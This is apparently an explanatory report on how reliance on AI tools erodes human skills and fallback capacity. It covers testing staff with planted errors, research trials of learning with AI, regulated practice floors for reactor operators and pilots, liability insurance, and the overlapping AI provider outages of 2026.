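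| Condition | Errors caught | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 0 + 1.645 | 1.645 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 1.348 + 1.645 | 2.993 |
| Target without the checker | 90% | 1.282 + 1.645 | 2.926 (after rounding) |

The staff do slightly better than the target with the checker, but they miss half of the errors without it, which nobody would know from the assisted score.

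The hit rate alone could also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that people had recovered skill when they had not. If the same people became more suspicious and accepted a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would catch 78.9% of errors without the checker instead of 50.0%. Their d′ would still be 1.645, because they would be no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. Being more suspicious might still be a sensible fallback during an outage.

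The scores can also help to separate automation bias from lost skill. If the staff and the checker contribute independent evidence, their squared d′ values add. 2.993 squared is about 8.96 and 1.645 squared is about 2.71, so the checker adds 6.25. The examiner then runs the checker alone on the same cases. If its own squared d′ is also 6.25, the staff are making full use of it. If it is 9, they are getting less from the checker than they could, either because they defer to it when they should use their own judgement or because its evidence overlaps with theirs. The examiner cannot tell from this test which is the cause, and there will be some shortfall anyway if the checker gives only a pass or fail rather than a graded score.

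If people were losing skill, their scores without AI would fall from one test to the next. If the checker's score falls when the examiner runs it on new cases from current work, the checker has developed a silent error.

### How many cases it takes, and what the test misses

With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ in this example is about 0.25, so an observed hit rate of 50% could reflect a true rate between about 31% and 69%. That range is narrow enough to show that the staff are far below a 90% target, but much too wide to detect a fall from 50% to 45%, which is roughly the effect of one period's loss of skill in the simulation. Detecting that fall would take thousands of cases in each test, by the same formula. The organisation can instead test less often, so that any loss has time to grow, or combine the results of many people. When false alarms are rare, the sound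 cases are the main source of uncertainty, so adding 300 more of them lowers the standard error to 0.16.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the manager of the benefits office wants to know whether her ten caseworkers would notice a wrong decision. She takes 200 old decisions, plants an error in 100 of them and allows 15 minutes for each. The test takes 50 hours of work, or five hours per caseworker. Testing them with the AI on a second set would take another 50 hours. Each caseworker would judge only 20 decisions, which is too few to score anyone individually, so she should use the result to assess the office as a whole and not to decide whose contract to renew.

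She also wouldn't learn from it how fast they work. A caseworker might catch every error and still take three times as long as the office can allow. In her inventory, she assumed that each caseworker could process 15 claims a week without AI. To check that number, she has to switch the AI off for a day or more and count the claims they complete.

Planting errors tests only whether people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. People may also try harder in a test than on an ordinary working day. That would be a serious flaw if Budzyń and colleagues are right that the trouble in Poland was a lack of focus. The manager could avoid this by mixing test cases into the normal workload without announcing when, as long as someone removes them before they affect a real claimant.

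Even an accurate measurement of a decline does not show its cause. Staff may have lost skill, stopped trying, or left and been replaced by beginners. Gan and Gan suggest finding the cause by introducing a new tool to different teams in random order and testing all of them repeatedly. Repeated tests would also show how quickly the skill fades, which an organisation needs to know to decide how much unaided practice to require.

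The formula is decades old and researchers understand it well, but the protocol built around it is a proposal. Gan and Gan call the protocol a set of assessment questions, not a validated checklist. An organisation that tries it will likely find problems that Gan and Gan did not foresee, probably beginning with how to agree on the right answers.

### A simpler test for one person

Someone who works alone doesn't need the formula. The freelance bookkeeper from the earlier example could ask her fellow bookkeeper for 20 short sets of old accounts, with a mistake planted in ten of them. She checks all 20 without AI, using her usual reference books, and notes how long it takes. Her colleague then counts the mistakes she found and the correct sets she wrongly questioned. On another day she does the same with AI on 20 different sets. She repeats the test without AI every few months, using new accounts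 each time.

With so few cases, she should ignore small changes. If she finds eight of the ten mistakes in spring and five in autumn, the drop could easily be luck, but a fall from nine to three probably isn't.

Some skills can't be checked against an answer key. To test whether she can still explain a tax return to a client, a skill she wanted to keep, she can explain one to her colleague with the AI off, while the colleague interrupts with questions that clients usually ask. To test her writing, she could write a page unaided and ask someone to compare it with a page from before she used AI, without telling them which is which. She will learn more from noting where she got stuck than from giving herself a mark. If she can still do the arithmetic but no longer knows which tax relief applies, she needs to practise identifying reliefs.

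## How a person can use AI and keep a skill

If someone does a task poorly without AI, what they should do about it depends on whether they ever had the skill. A beginner who uses AI may never learn it, while an experienced person may lose it through lack of practice. Researchers have run many trials on learning with AI. Far fewer studies follow experienced people, so advice on keeping a skill relies more on older research into how skills fade.

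### Learning a skill with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025) compared two kinds of AI help in mathematics lessons for nearly 1,000 high school pupils. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the school was in Turkey and each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on problems and then took an exam without books or computers. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had either a plain chatbot based on GPT-4 or a version that gave hints instead of answers.

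During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only textbooks. On the exam, which was hard, they scored 17% lower, with about 27 marks out of 100 compared with the textbook group's 32. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same on the exam.

The hints may not be the only reason the hint-giving version avoided the harm. It also contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas the plain chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time. The message pupils sent the plain chatbot most often was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues checked whether the chatbot's errors explained the low exam scores, and concluded that the main problem was pupils using it as a "crutch".

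Better models do not remove this problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults worked on a series of fraction problems with an assistant that had the correct solutions. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, against 73% for people who never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems, and the AI could have helped weak participants meet that threshold. When they repeated the experiment and excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was available, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

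In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, and Liu, Christian and colleagues suspect that people had come to expect immediate answers and gave up sooner. Budzyń and colleagues suspected something similar of the Polish doctors.

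Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, it was still 3.9 points ahead.

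Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things. The few who had it do the work handed in better essays that day, but their essays were no better a week later, when they wrote without AI. The result probably differs from the Turkish one because the tasks were different. The undergraduates had to understand new material, which AI can explain, while the pupils needed to practise on problems that the chatbot could solve for them.

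### What programmers did with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning at work by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks within 35 minutes using a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. They had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15.

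The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, against one for those with AI) and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

Shen and Tamkin then used screen recordings to sort the programmers with AI into six groups.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
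|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI generate code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

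The seven programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as programmers without AI and took no longer. Typing out the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored no better than those who pasted it. These groups are tiny, though, and the better programmers may just have asked better questions.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would remember months later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a longer trial with 120 participants. People who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. On the other hand, employees may have more reason to learn a library than people paid a flat fee for an hour's work.

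A well-known MIT study of essay writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), adds little to this evidence. Liu, Christian and colleagues list it among studies with small samples. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the blogger Goedecke compares its structure with that of Shen and Tamkin's study and questions the common assumption that such papers prove AI makes people "slower and dumber". The papers don't prove this, since Shen and Tamkin's result covers only one new skill and an hour's work, and the larger trials show that the effect depends on the task and the kind of help.

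### Keeping a skill already learned

Cognitive skills and skills that require accuracy fade faster than physical ones, according to the 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues. A 2020 review of safety-critical professions by Vlasblom and colleagues, which Gan and Gan also cite, found that retention depends on the initial training, later practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task. A programmer who starts using AI for all her work would therefore probably become slow at tracing a fault through several parts of a program long before she lost the ability to write a simple function.

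Spreading practice over several sessions generally helps people remember for longer than doing it all at once. Practice that feels harder often has longer-lasting effects too. Fan explains that people learn partly through the effort of recalling something, checking it and correcting mistakes, so an assistant that spares them this effort may also keep them from learning. These findings do not show exactly how often a person should practice a skill they have handed to AI. A weekly session is a reasonable guess, which they can adjust once they have some test results.

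AI may harm the skills of experienced people less than those of beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell which of its suggestions were worth learning from. But the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experienced doctors lose skill, and the link between pilots' recent practice and how well they fly is only a correlation. The argument that experienced people should practice regularly therefore rests more on general research about memory and skill than on trials with AI.

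### Choosing skills and habits

One person can probably keep up two or three skills. For most programmers, finding faults should be one of them, because they need it to notice when the AI is wrong and may have to do it before anyone can help. They don't need to remember the exact wording of commands, because they can look it up.

Attempting a task before asking AI keeps a person practising. A translator, for example, could draft a difficult paragraph before opening the machine's version. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi suggest that learners make their own assessment before they see the AI's, and write down why if they change their mind. They also cite an experiment with 199 people in which screens that made users think harder about the AI's recommendations reduced over-reliance, although users liked them less. This supports the habit as protection against automation bias, but the claim that it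 also preserves a skill for years is an inference.

Asking for hints or criticism instead of answers has the best support from trials, at least for people who are still learning. Besides the Turkish trial, Fan describes one in which 968 people practised empathic communication with evaluation and guidance from an AI system, and improved considerably. But hints can be too vague. In a trial with 329 students, those who received only questions for reflection revised their work less often than those who received direct feedback, and a mixture of the two worked best. A programmer might therefore ask which part of her code contains the fault and why it matters, then write the correction herself. These trials randomly assigned the kind of help people received, but not how much they thought about it, so someone who reads hints passively may gain nothing.

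After using an AI answer, a person can close it and explain the result from memory, including why it works and what would make it fail. This suggestion is an inference from memory research. The two programmers who questioned the AI about its code and then scored 86% did something similar, but a sample of two is very weak evidence.

Regular sessions without AI work only if the AI is off. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, with stricter instructions, about a quarter still did. Logging out or disconnecting from the internet is safer than relying on willpower.

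Even a small obstacle may reduce how often someone asks for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants asked the AI for more help when it was easy to get. Those with easy access to help also improved less than people without AI, but that difference could well be due to chance.

A monthly self-test is useful because people misjudge their own learning. In Turkey, pupils who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the hint-giving version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were more aware of the problem, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

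### A programmer's month

Suppose a programmer works 160 hours a month and finishes coding tasks twice as fast with AI as without it. She wants to keep her ability to find bugs and understand the code she is responsible for, but doesn't mind losing her other coding skills. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

| Activity | Time spent | Output given up, in hours of normal work |
|---|---|---|
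| Four three-hour coding sessions without AI | 12 hours | 6 |
| Looking for each of 24 faults for ten minutes before asking AI | 4 hours | 4 |
| Explaining each of 24 AI-written changes from memory, five minutes each | 2 hours | 2 |
| Self-test on six old faults, 20 minutes each | 2 hours | 2 |
| Total | 20 hours | 14 |

In 12 hours without AI she does the work that would take six with it, so she loses only six hours to these sessions. She will lose less than four hours to the ten-minute searches if she finds some of the faults herself. In total she gives up a little under 9% of her monthly output.

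She uses the sessions for real work that isn't urgent, and picks unfamiliar problems when she can, because the problems she faces during an outage won't all be easy. In a week when every task is urgent, she could set herself an exercise instead, but she would then lose the full three hours of working time. Gan and Gan note that in medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught some specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

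For the self-test, she takes faults from the project's history that colleagues fixed and she has never seen, so the right answer is already on record. She notes how many she finds and how long each takes. Six faults a month are too few to show a trend, so she compares three-month totals. If her total drops from 14 out of 18 to seven, she should practise more. If her results hold steady for half a year, she could try sessions every other week, which would save three hours of output a month.

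The same routine loses her more working time as AI improves. If a new model makes her four times as fast as she is unaided, she does only three hours' worth of normal work in her 12 hours without it, and the month's loss rises from 14 hours to 17. The loss can never exceed the 20 hours she spends on the routine, but she will feel it more in each session, just when a better tool makes the practice seem less necessary.

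### A personal fallback kit

Practice is of little use during an outage if the person can't reach the material they need, so it helps to prepare a small fallback kit. Advice on what to put in it is based on common sense rather than trials.

The programmer's kit would start with documents saved on her own computer. These would include the manuals for her programming languages and libraries, an up-to-date copy of the code, and notes on how to run and test it. She would also export any useful instructions or explanations she has stored in an AI service. A translator would instead save dictionaries, glossaries of each client's preferred terms, and earlier translations.

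She also sets up a second AI tool from a different provider and checks that her employer's confidentiality rules allow it. Two providers can be down at the same time, as happened in September 2026, so a small open-weight model on her own computer would also be useful if the machine can run it. It would probably be less capable than her usual tool, so she should find out in advance which tasks it can handle.

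The last part of the kit is a list of two colleagues who know the parts of the system she doesn't, with a way to contact them that doesn't rely on the failed tool. She should ask them beforehand if they're willing to help, and offer to do the same for them.

She can test the kit during one of her monthly sessions without AI, with the internet also off. A missing manual would cause much less trouble then than two hours before a deadline.

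### When an employer rewards only speed

Suppose the programmer's employer ranks staff by how many tasks they finish. If she practises, she finishes about 9% fewer than an equally good colleague who doesn't, and in an ordinary month the employer sees no benefit. Her practice helps only when the AI fails or makes a mistake that she catches, and then much of the benefit goes to the employer and its customers. The penalty for finishing fewer tasks, perhaps a lower bonus, falls on her, so even someone who values the skill has a good reason to stop practising.

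Deadlines make this worse. Once managers plan work around the speed of AI, a three-hour session without it can make her late. She could practise in the evenings, but 14 hours a month is a lot of unpaid work, and most people would give it up. Shen and Tamkin warn that junior staff under time pressure may use AI to finish as fast as possible and fail to develop their skills. They told participants in their study to work as fast as they could, which may have pushed some towards copying.

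Some habits are easier to keep under this pressure because they take little time. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who asked the AI to explain its code needed about 24 minutes for the tasks, compared with 19.5 minutes for those who had AI write everything. A freelancer can raise her prices to cover practice time, if her clients will pay them. An employee can show her manager her self-test results and ask for practice sessions to count as working time. Anthropic advises managers to make sure engineers keep learning as they work.

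A manager may still refuse to give an employee time to practise, for reasons that make sense to the business. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation may cut practice as its tools improve, even when it knows its staff will lose skill, because human skill adds less while the tools work. The employee can't change that calculation by being more disciplined. If the organisation needs her to be able to work without AI, it has to give her time to practise and stop counting that time against her.

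## Setting how much unaided practice an organisation keeps

An organisation that wants its staff to keep a skill can set a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent work that each person must do without AI. Few companies have done anything like this. When the consultancy BCG surveyed 70 senior executives, half said people in their organisations were already losing skills because of AI, but only one company in ten had a strategy or targeted initiatives to prevent it. The law has required practice floors in nuclear power and aviation for decades.

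### Reactor operators and airline pilots

The *Licenses* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require a licensed operator at a US nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role every calendar quarter. Before resuming the role, an operator who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers.

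Automatic systems may do most of the controlling during a control-room shift, so a shift doesn't necessarily give operators unaided practice. But the rules also list specific exercises. Every year, where the plant's design allows, operators must practise controlling the steam generators or their water supply by hand and dealing with events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years they must do other exercises, including responding to the failure of an automatic control system. They can do much of this on a simulator. They must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test, and the plant must keep their answers and results.

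The rule for airline pilots, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section, is much lighter. A pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and a simulator counts. The rule does not require the pilot to fly them by hand. A similar rule for charter and commuter flights, in the Code's *Pilot qualifications* section, comes closer to requiring this because the pilot must make the landings "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls".

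Gan and Gan describe how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to get pilots to fly by hand more often. In January 2013 it pointed to an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Later that year a working group from government and industry made a similar recommendation. But in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at flying by hand, and was not well placed to determine how often they did it. The takeoff and landing rule in force in July 2026 still doesn't mention hand flying, though airlines' training programmes may require more.

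The reactor rules are the better model for an office because they require a minimum amount of work, specified tasks and a test. But neither industry has proved that such a minimum preserves skill, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of this evidence isolates the effect of practice on later skill.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act relies on competent people to oversee AI, but it sets no minimum amount of unaided practice. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and are aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would check that they could cope while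 part of the system was unavailable. A caseworker who qualified ten years ago and has since only approved the AI's decisions might still count as competent.

The EU has also postponed both articles. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as deciding who is entitled to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities using such systems must still comply by 2 August 2030, so a town that installs a claims system in early 2027 could run it for three years before the articles apply.

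Under the same regulation, employers no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, but they must still take measures to help them learn. Staff who know about AI may still be unable to work without it. The European Commission is to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could specify how often overseers should practise or take a test without AI.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

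A floor needs a target, and Gan and Gan offer a way to calculate one. Suppose a share q of people's skill survives each period, and training that starts when the AI fails takes L periods to have any effect. Until then the organisation has only the skill it started with, which keeps shrinking. To still have enough just before the training takes effect, it needs

starting stock = requirement ÷ q^(L−1)

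If q is 0.9 and L is 4, a team that starts with exactly the skill it needs will have 90% of it after one period, 81% after two and 72.9% after three. It should therefore start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or 1.372 times the requirement. The multiple grows quickly when skill fades faster or training takes longer.

| Skill surviving each period | Training takes 2 periods | 4 periods | 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
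| 95% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 4.77 |

Training already under way lowers the starting stock required. In the example with q = 0.9 and L = 4, if trainees will add 0.2 times the required skill two periods into the outage, a starting stock of 1.125 is enough.

Gan and Gan measure skill with the squared d′ from a test with planted errors, after subtracting what people without the specific training would score, so a stock of 1.372 doesn't mean 37% more staff. But the same arithmetic works for anything that shrinks by a fixed share each period, including the number of people who can do a job.

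The formula assumes that people don't regain skill by working without AI during the outage. This may be reasonable for someone watching for a rare error, but the benefits office's caseworkers would be deciding claims by hand all day and would probably get better at it. The manager would mainly lose capacity through people leaving. Suppose one in ten leaves each quarter and training replacements takes three quarters. By the third quarter, 81% of the original staff would remain, so to decide 100 urgent claims a week throughout, the office must start with the capacity for 100 ÷ 0.81, or about 123. Ten skilled caseworkers can decide 150. If only seven of them still have the skill, they can decide 105, which is enough in the first quarter but not in the second.

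Finding q is the hard part. Gan and Gan chose 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple and use 0.85 in their larger model, but neither value is an estimate. An organisation would have to work out its own q from repeated tests and practice records. That value determines how much skill practice has to replace, which is a tenth of the stock every period if q is 0.9. The organisation can learn how many hours of practice that takes only from its own tests.

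### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan also modelled how much skill an organisation would keep if nobody required it to keep any. Staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, and each period the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. It knows that skills fade, and it bears the full cost of every missed error. They ran the model with three checkers of different quality.

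| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker catches almost every error until the checker fails. It then catches about one in five, compared with one in eight for people with no specific training.

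This happens even if the organisation is not careless. In the model, human skill helps to catch errors even while the checker works. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so an extra hour of practice prevents less harm and is no longer worthwhile. The organisation starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, so most of the gap closes within ten periods. The actual time depends on the length of a period, which the model does not specify.

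The organisation is still better off overall with the best checker. In the long run it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest.

The numbers depend on values that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. In their model, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, in interruptions averaging about eight periods. That is far more downtime than most AI services have, and with rarer failures the organisation would presumably keep even less practice. They also fix the false-alarm rate at 5% and assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that what people notice is independent of what the checker finds. The 21.5% applies after a long spell without interruptions, which is the worst time for a failure.

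The direction of the result depends mainly on the assumption that a better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working. Some tools make skill more useful, because an expert gets more out of them than a novice does. A scanner that shows finer detail, for example, may help an experienced radiologist more than a new one, which would give a hospital more reason to keep its radiologists skilled. The assumption seems plausible for a checker that only marks errors, but the 53-point gap should not be read as a forecast.

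### What a floor costs, and why firms keep too little

A floor on unaided skill would have prevented the worst of this while adding fairly little to total cost. Gan and Gan tested a floor that required each organisation to always keep enough skill to catch at least half of errors without the checker. It added no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations kept that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it raised the total cost of missed errors, practice and training by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. That increase was about a fifth of the saving from using the best checker instead of the intermediate one, which had a total cost of 1.203.

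A stricter floor would require more practice. Catching 90% of errors takes 3.4 times as much skill as catching half of them, unless staff accept more false alarms during an outage. A floor is unnecessary where work can safely wait or a second checker would still be running.

One practical advantage of a floor is that an organisation can set it without guessing how likely an outage is. It would need that probability to calculate the cheapest amount of practice, and few have had enough serious outages to estimate it.

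So far the organisation in the model has borne all the harm from its errors, but real organisations rarely do. If the benefits office decides claims late, the claimants miss their rent. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the checker first fails, that organisation catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. The floor would also cost it more, because most of the benefit would go to other people, so it has a stronger reason to resist one.

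### Liability insurance as a remedy

Making organisations pay for the harm they cause should give them more reason to keep their staff skilled. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models a professional firm, such as an audit practice, that works with AI. Its reports read equally well whether or not anyone there could catch the AI's mistakes, so clients can't judge its competence from them. But the firm can promise to compensate clients for mistakes that get through. A firm with skilled staff pays out less often, so promising large compensation costs it less and can serve as evidence of its skill.

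In Bauer's illustrative example, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs. Skilled staff catch about 84% of the failures and unskilled staff 17%, and clients can prove 60% of the failures that staff miss. If each firm promises €100 for every proven failure, the skilled firm should expect to pay about €2.40 a job and the unskilled one about €12.40, so keeping the skill saves about €10 a job in expected payouts.

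Insurance can remove much of that saving. Suppose an insurer covers 60% of each payment and charges both firms the same premium because it doesn't check how they work. The skilled firm then saves only €4, on the 40% it still pays itself. If the insurer audits training logs, staff rosters and drills, and sets each firm's premium accordingly, the saving rises to about €11.50. This is more than the saving without insurance because the insurer's 25% markup adds more to the unskilled firm's premium.

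In the model, however, an insurer left to itself chooses not to audit, because audits cost money and charging a whole profession the same premium lets it profit from overcharging the skilled firms. Bauer concludes that selling firms more cover would not help clients tell skilled firms from unskilled ones. He proposes a standard for disclosing or documenting how insurers check the firms they insure, so that a skilled firm could pay for an audit and benefit from it.

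These results are theoretical, with no data behind them. They hold for a market with only two contracts, a fixed promise or none, and even there firms may all end up not making the promise. They also require that clients can prove a mistake happened. As AI improves, firms without skilled staff do almost as well as firms with them, until clients can no longer use the promise to tell the two apart on small jobs.

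According to Bauer, insurers began selling dedicated AI liability cover in 2025 and 2026, while general liability policies began excluding generative AI in January 2026. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

Even perfect liability would not replace a required minimum of unaided practice. At best, liability makes an organisation behave as if it bore all the harm, and in Gan and Gan's model an organisation that did so still gave up practice once its checker was good enough. A regulator that wants staff to be able to cope with an outage whenever it comes has to require that ability directly.

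### How practice floors fail

Suppose the manager of the benefits office requires each caseworker to decide claims without AI for half a day a week. In that time a caseworker decides 1.5 claims instead of four, so the ten of them decide 25 fewer claims a week. To catch up, the office needs about three extra days of a caseworker's time each week.

A caseworker can meet the floor on paper with little practice, by logging the half day and then spending it in meetings or leaving the AI on. Some voluntary schemes have a related weakness. BCG describes an Indian bank that holds a session without AI on the first Friday of each month, with case discussions, design exercises and briefings. These may be useful, but a loan officer who discusses a case study is not practising loan assessment. BCG also warns that certification rates can rise while people's ability does not. The manager should therefore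 use the claims system's records to count the claims that caseworkers decided with the AI switched off, and also test the caseworkers' ability.

Caseworkers may also choose easy claims, especially if she still measures their speed. Assigning claims at random would stop this, but each caseworker decides only about six a month unaided, so an exception that affects 2% of claims would come up once or twice a year, too seldom for the caseworker to remember how it works. She could assign four claims at random and take the other two from old files that contain the difficult exceptions, much as the reactor rules list the events that operators must practise. The airline rule is weaker here because only pilots who have missed their three takeoffs and landings must do a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, although other training rules apply to everyone.

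Exemptions usually start with a good reason. The Code of Federal Regulations requires only four hours a quarter from operators of non-power reactors. The FAA can relax the takeoff and landing rule for airlines that fly closely related aircraft, but the airline must show that this is equally safe, and the FAA can withdraw the permission at any time. An office is likely to be less strict. The manager might suspend practice during the January rush and plan to resume once the backlog is gone. But practice itself adds 25 claims a week to the backlog, so unless she has paid for the extra staff time, she will always have a reason to wait.

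She can limit this by giving every exemption an end date and reporting how many she grants to someone outside the office, such as the town's auditor. Caseworkers who have missed a quarter's practice could spend a week deciding claims beside a colleague who has kept up, much as reactor operators do before they resume. She should never exempt the whole team at once, because this works only if some colleague has kept up.

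## Holding a technical backup for an AI system

Skilled people can replace an AI system only where they can work fast enough. Where they can't, as with the benefits office's payment check, the backup has to be other software. Software that closely resembles the main AI system is the easiest to switch to, but it is also the most likely to fail at the same time.

### The outages of 2026

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's models returned errors in its Claude chatbot, its coding tool and its API, which other companies' software uses to access the models (Anthropic, *Elevated errors across multiple models*, 2026). Anthropic opened the incident at 06:04 UTC and closed it at 11:49 (Anthropic, 2026). It had identified the cause by 06:39 but did not publish it on its status page.

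Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also called xAI), which makes the Grok chatbot, had service problems at the same time on 3 September. The times below for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Pulsetic's copies of their incident records, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The times for SpaceXAI come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

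| Provider | Date | Time (UTC) | Duration | Cause the provider gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 June | 06:04–11:49 | 5 h 45 min | None published |
| Anthropic | 3 September | 13:26–16:23 | 2 h 57 min | An "infrastructure issue" |
| OpenAI | 3 September | 14:58–16:55 | 1 h 57 min | "A routing error" |
| SpaceXAI | 3 September | 13:30–17:07 | 3 h 37 min | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |

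These explanations give little detail. SpaceXAI did not say what went wrong in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). It apologized to unnamed partners, which suggests that other companies' services also run there. None of the three has linked the incidents, and CircleID found no evidence of a shared cloud or network failure, so a common cause is possible but unproven.

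Ticong calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's record has a later start time, which reduces the overlap to 78 minutes. Some requests probably still got through during the overlap. OpenAI's record also lists only ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, not its API, so a company whose software could switch to that API may have kept working.

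The benefits office could have waited out every one of these outages, so it needs a backup mainly for longer losses of service, such as when a provider collapses or withdraws. But a two-hour outage matters a great deal to a hospital that uses AI to find suspected strokes.

### How much downtime a second provider removes

An AI provider could realistically be down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) reported API uptime of 99.46% for the 90 days to 26 August and 99.17% for the 90 days to 10 June. OpenAI (2026) claims 99.99% uptime for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026, but that figure is an average over all customers and models, and some customers may have had much worse service.

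A customer who can switch instantly to a second provider loses service only when both are down.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 8,760 × 0.005 | 44 hours |
| Two independent providers | 8,760 × 0.005 × 0.005 | 13 minutes |
| Two providers that share a tenth of their downtime | 8,760 × (0.0005 + 0.0045 × 0.0045) | 4.6 hours |

In the last row, 0.0005 is the share of the year when a single event disables both providers (a common-cause failure). The product 0.0045 × 0.0045 is the chance that both are down at the same time for unrelated reasons. Common-cause failures account for nearly all of the 4.6 hours. Adding a third provider with the same weakness would save only about 11 minutes a year, so the customer would gain more by finding out what the first two have in common.

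In November 2026, two AI providers had trouble with the same outside service. Anthropic's and OpenAI's products can both search a customer's email and files through a connection to Microsoft 365. According to Anthropic (2026), a fault at Microsoft disrupted its connection for almost 25 hours. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* says that OpenAI reported trouble with its own connection on the same day. A customer who switched between the two providers would still have had difficulty reaching the files.

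The September overlap alone lasted six or seven times as long as the 13 minutes a year that two independent providers would be expected to be down together. It could still have been chance, because if outages last two hours on average, two independent providers should overlap for about an hour once every four or five years. Outages may also cluster in busy hours, which would make overlaps more common even if the providers shared no equipment.

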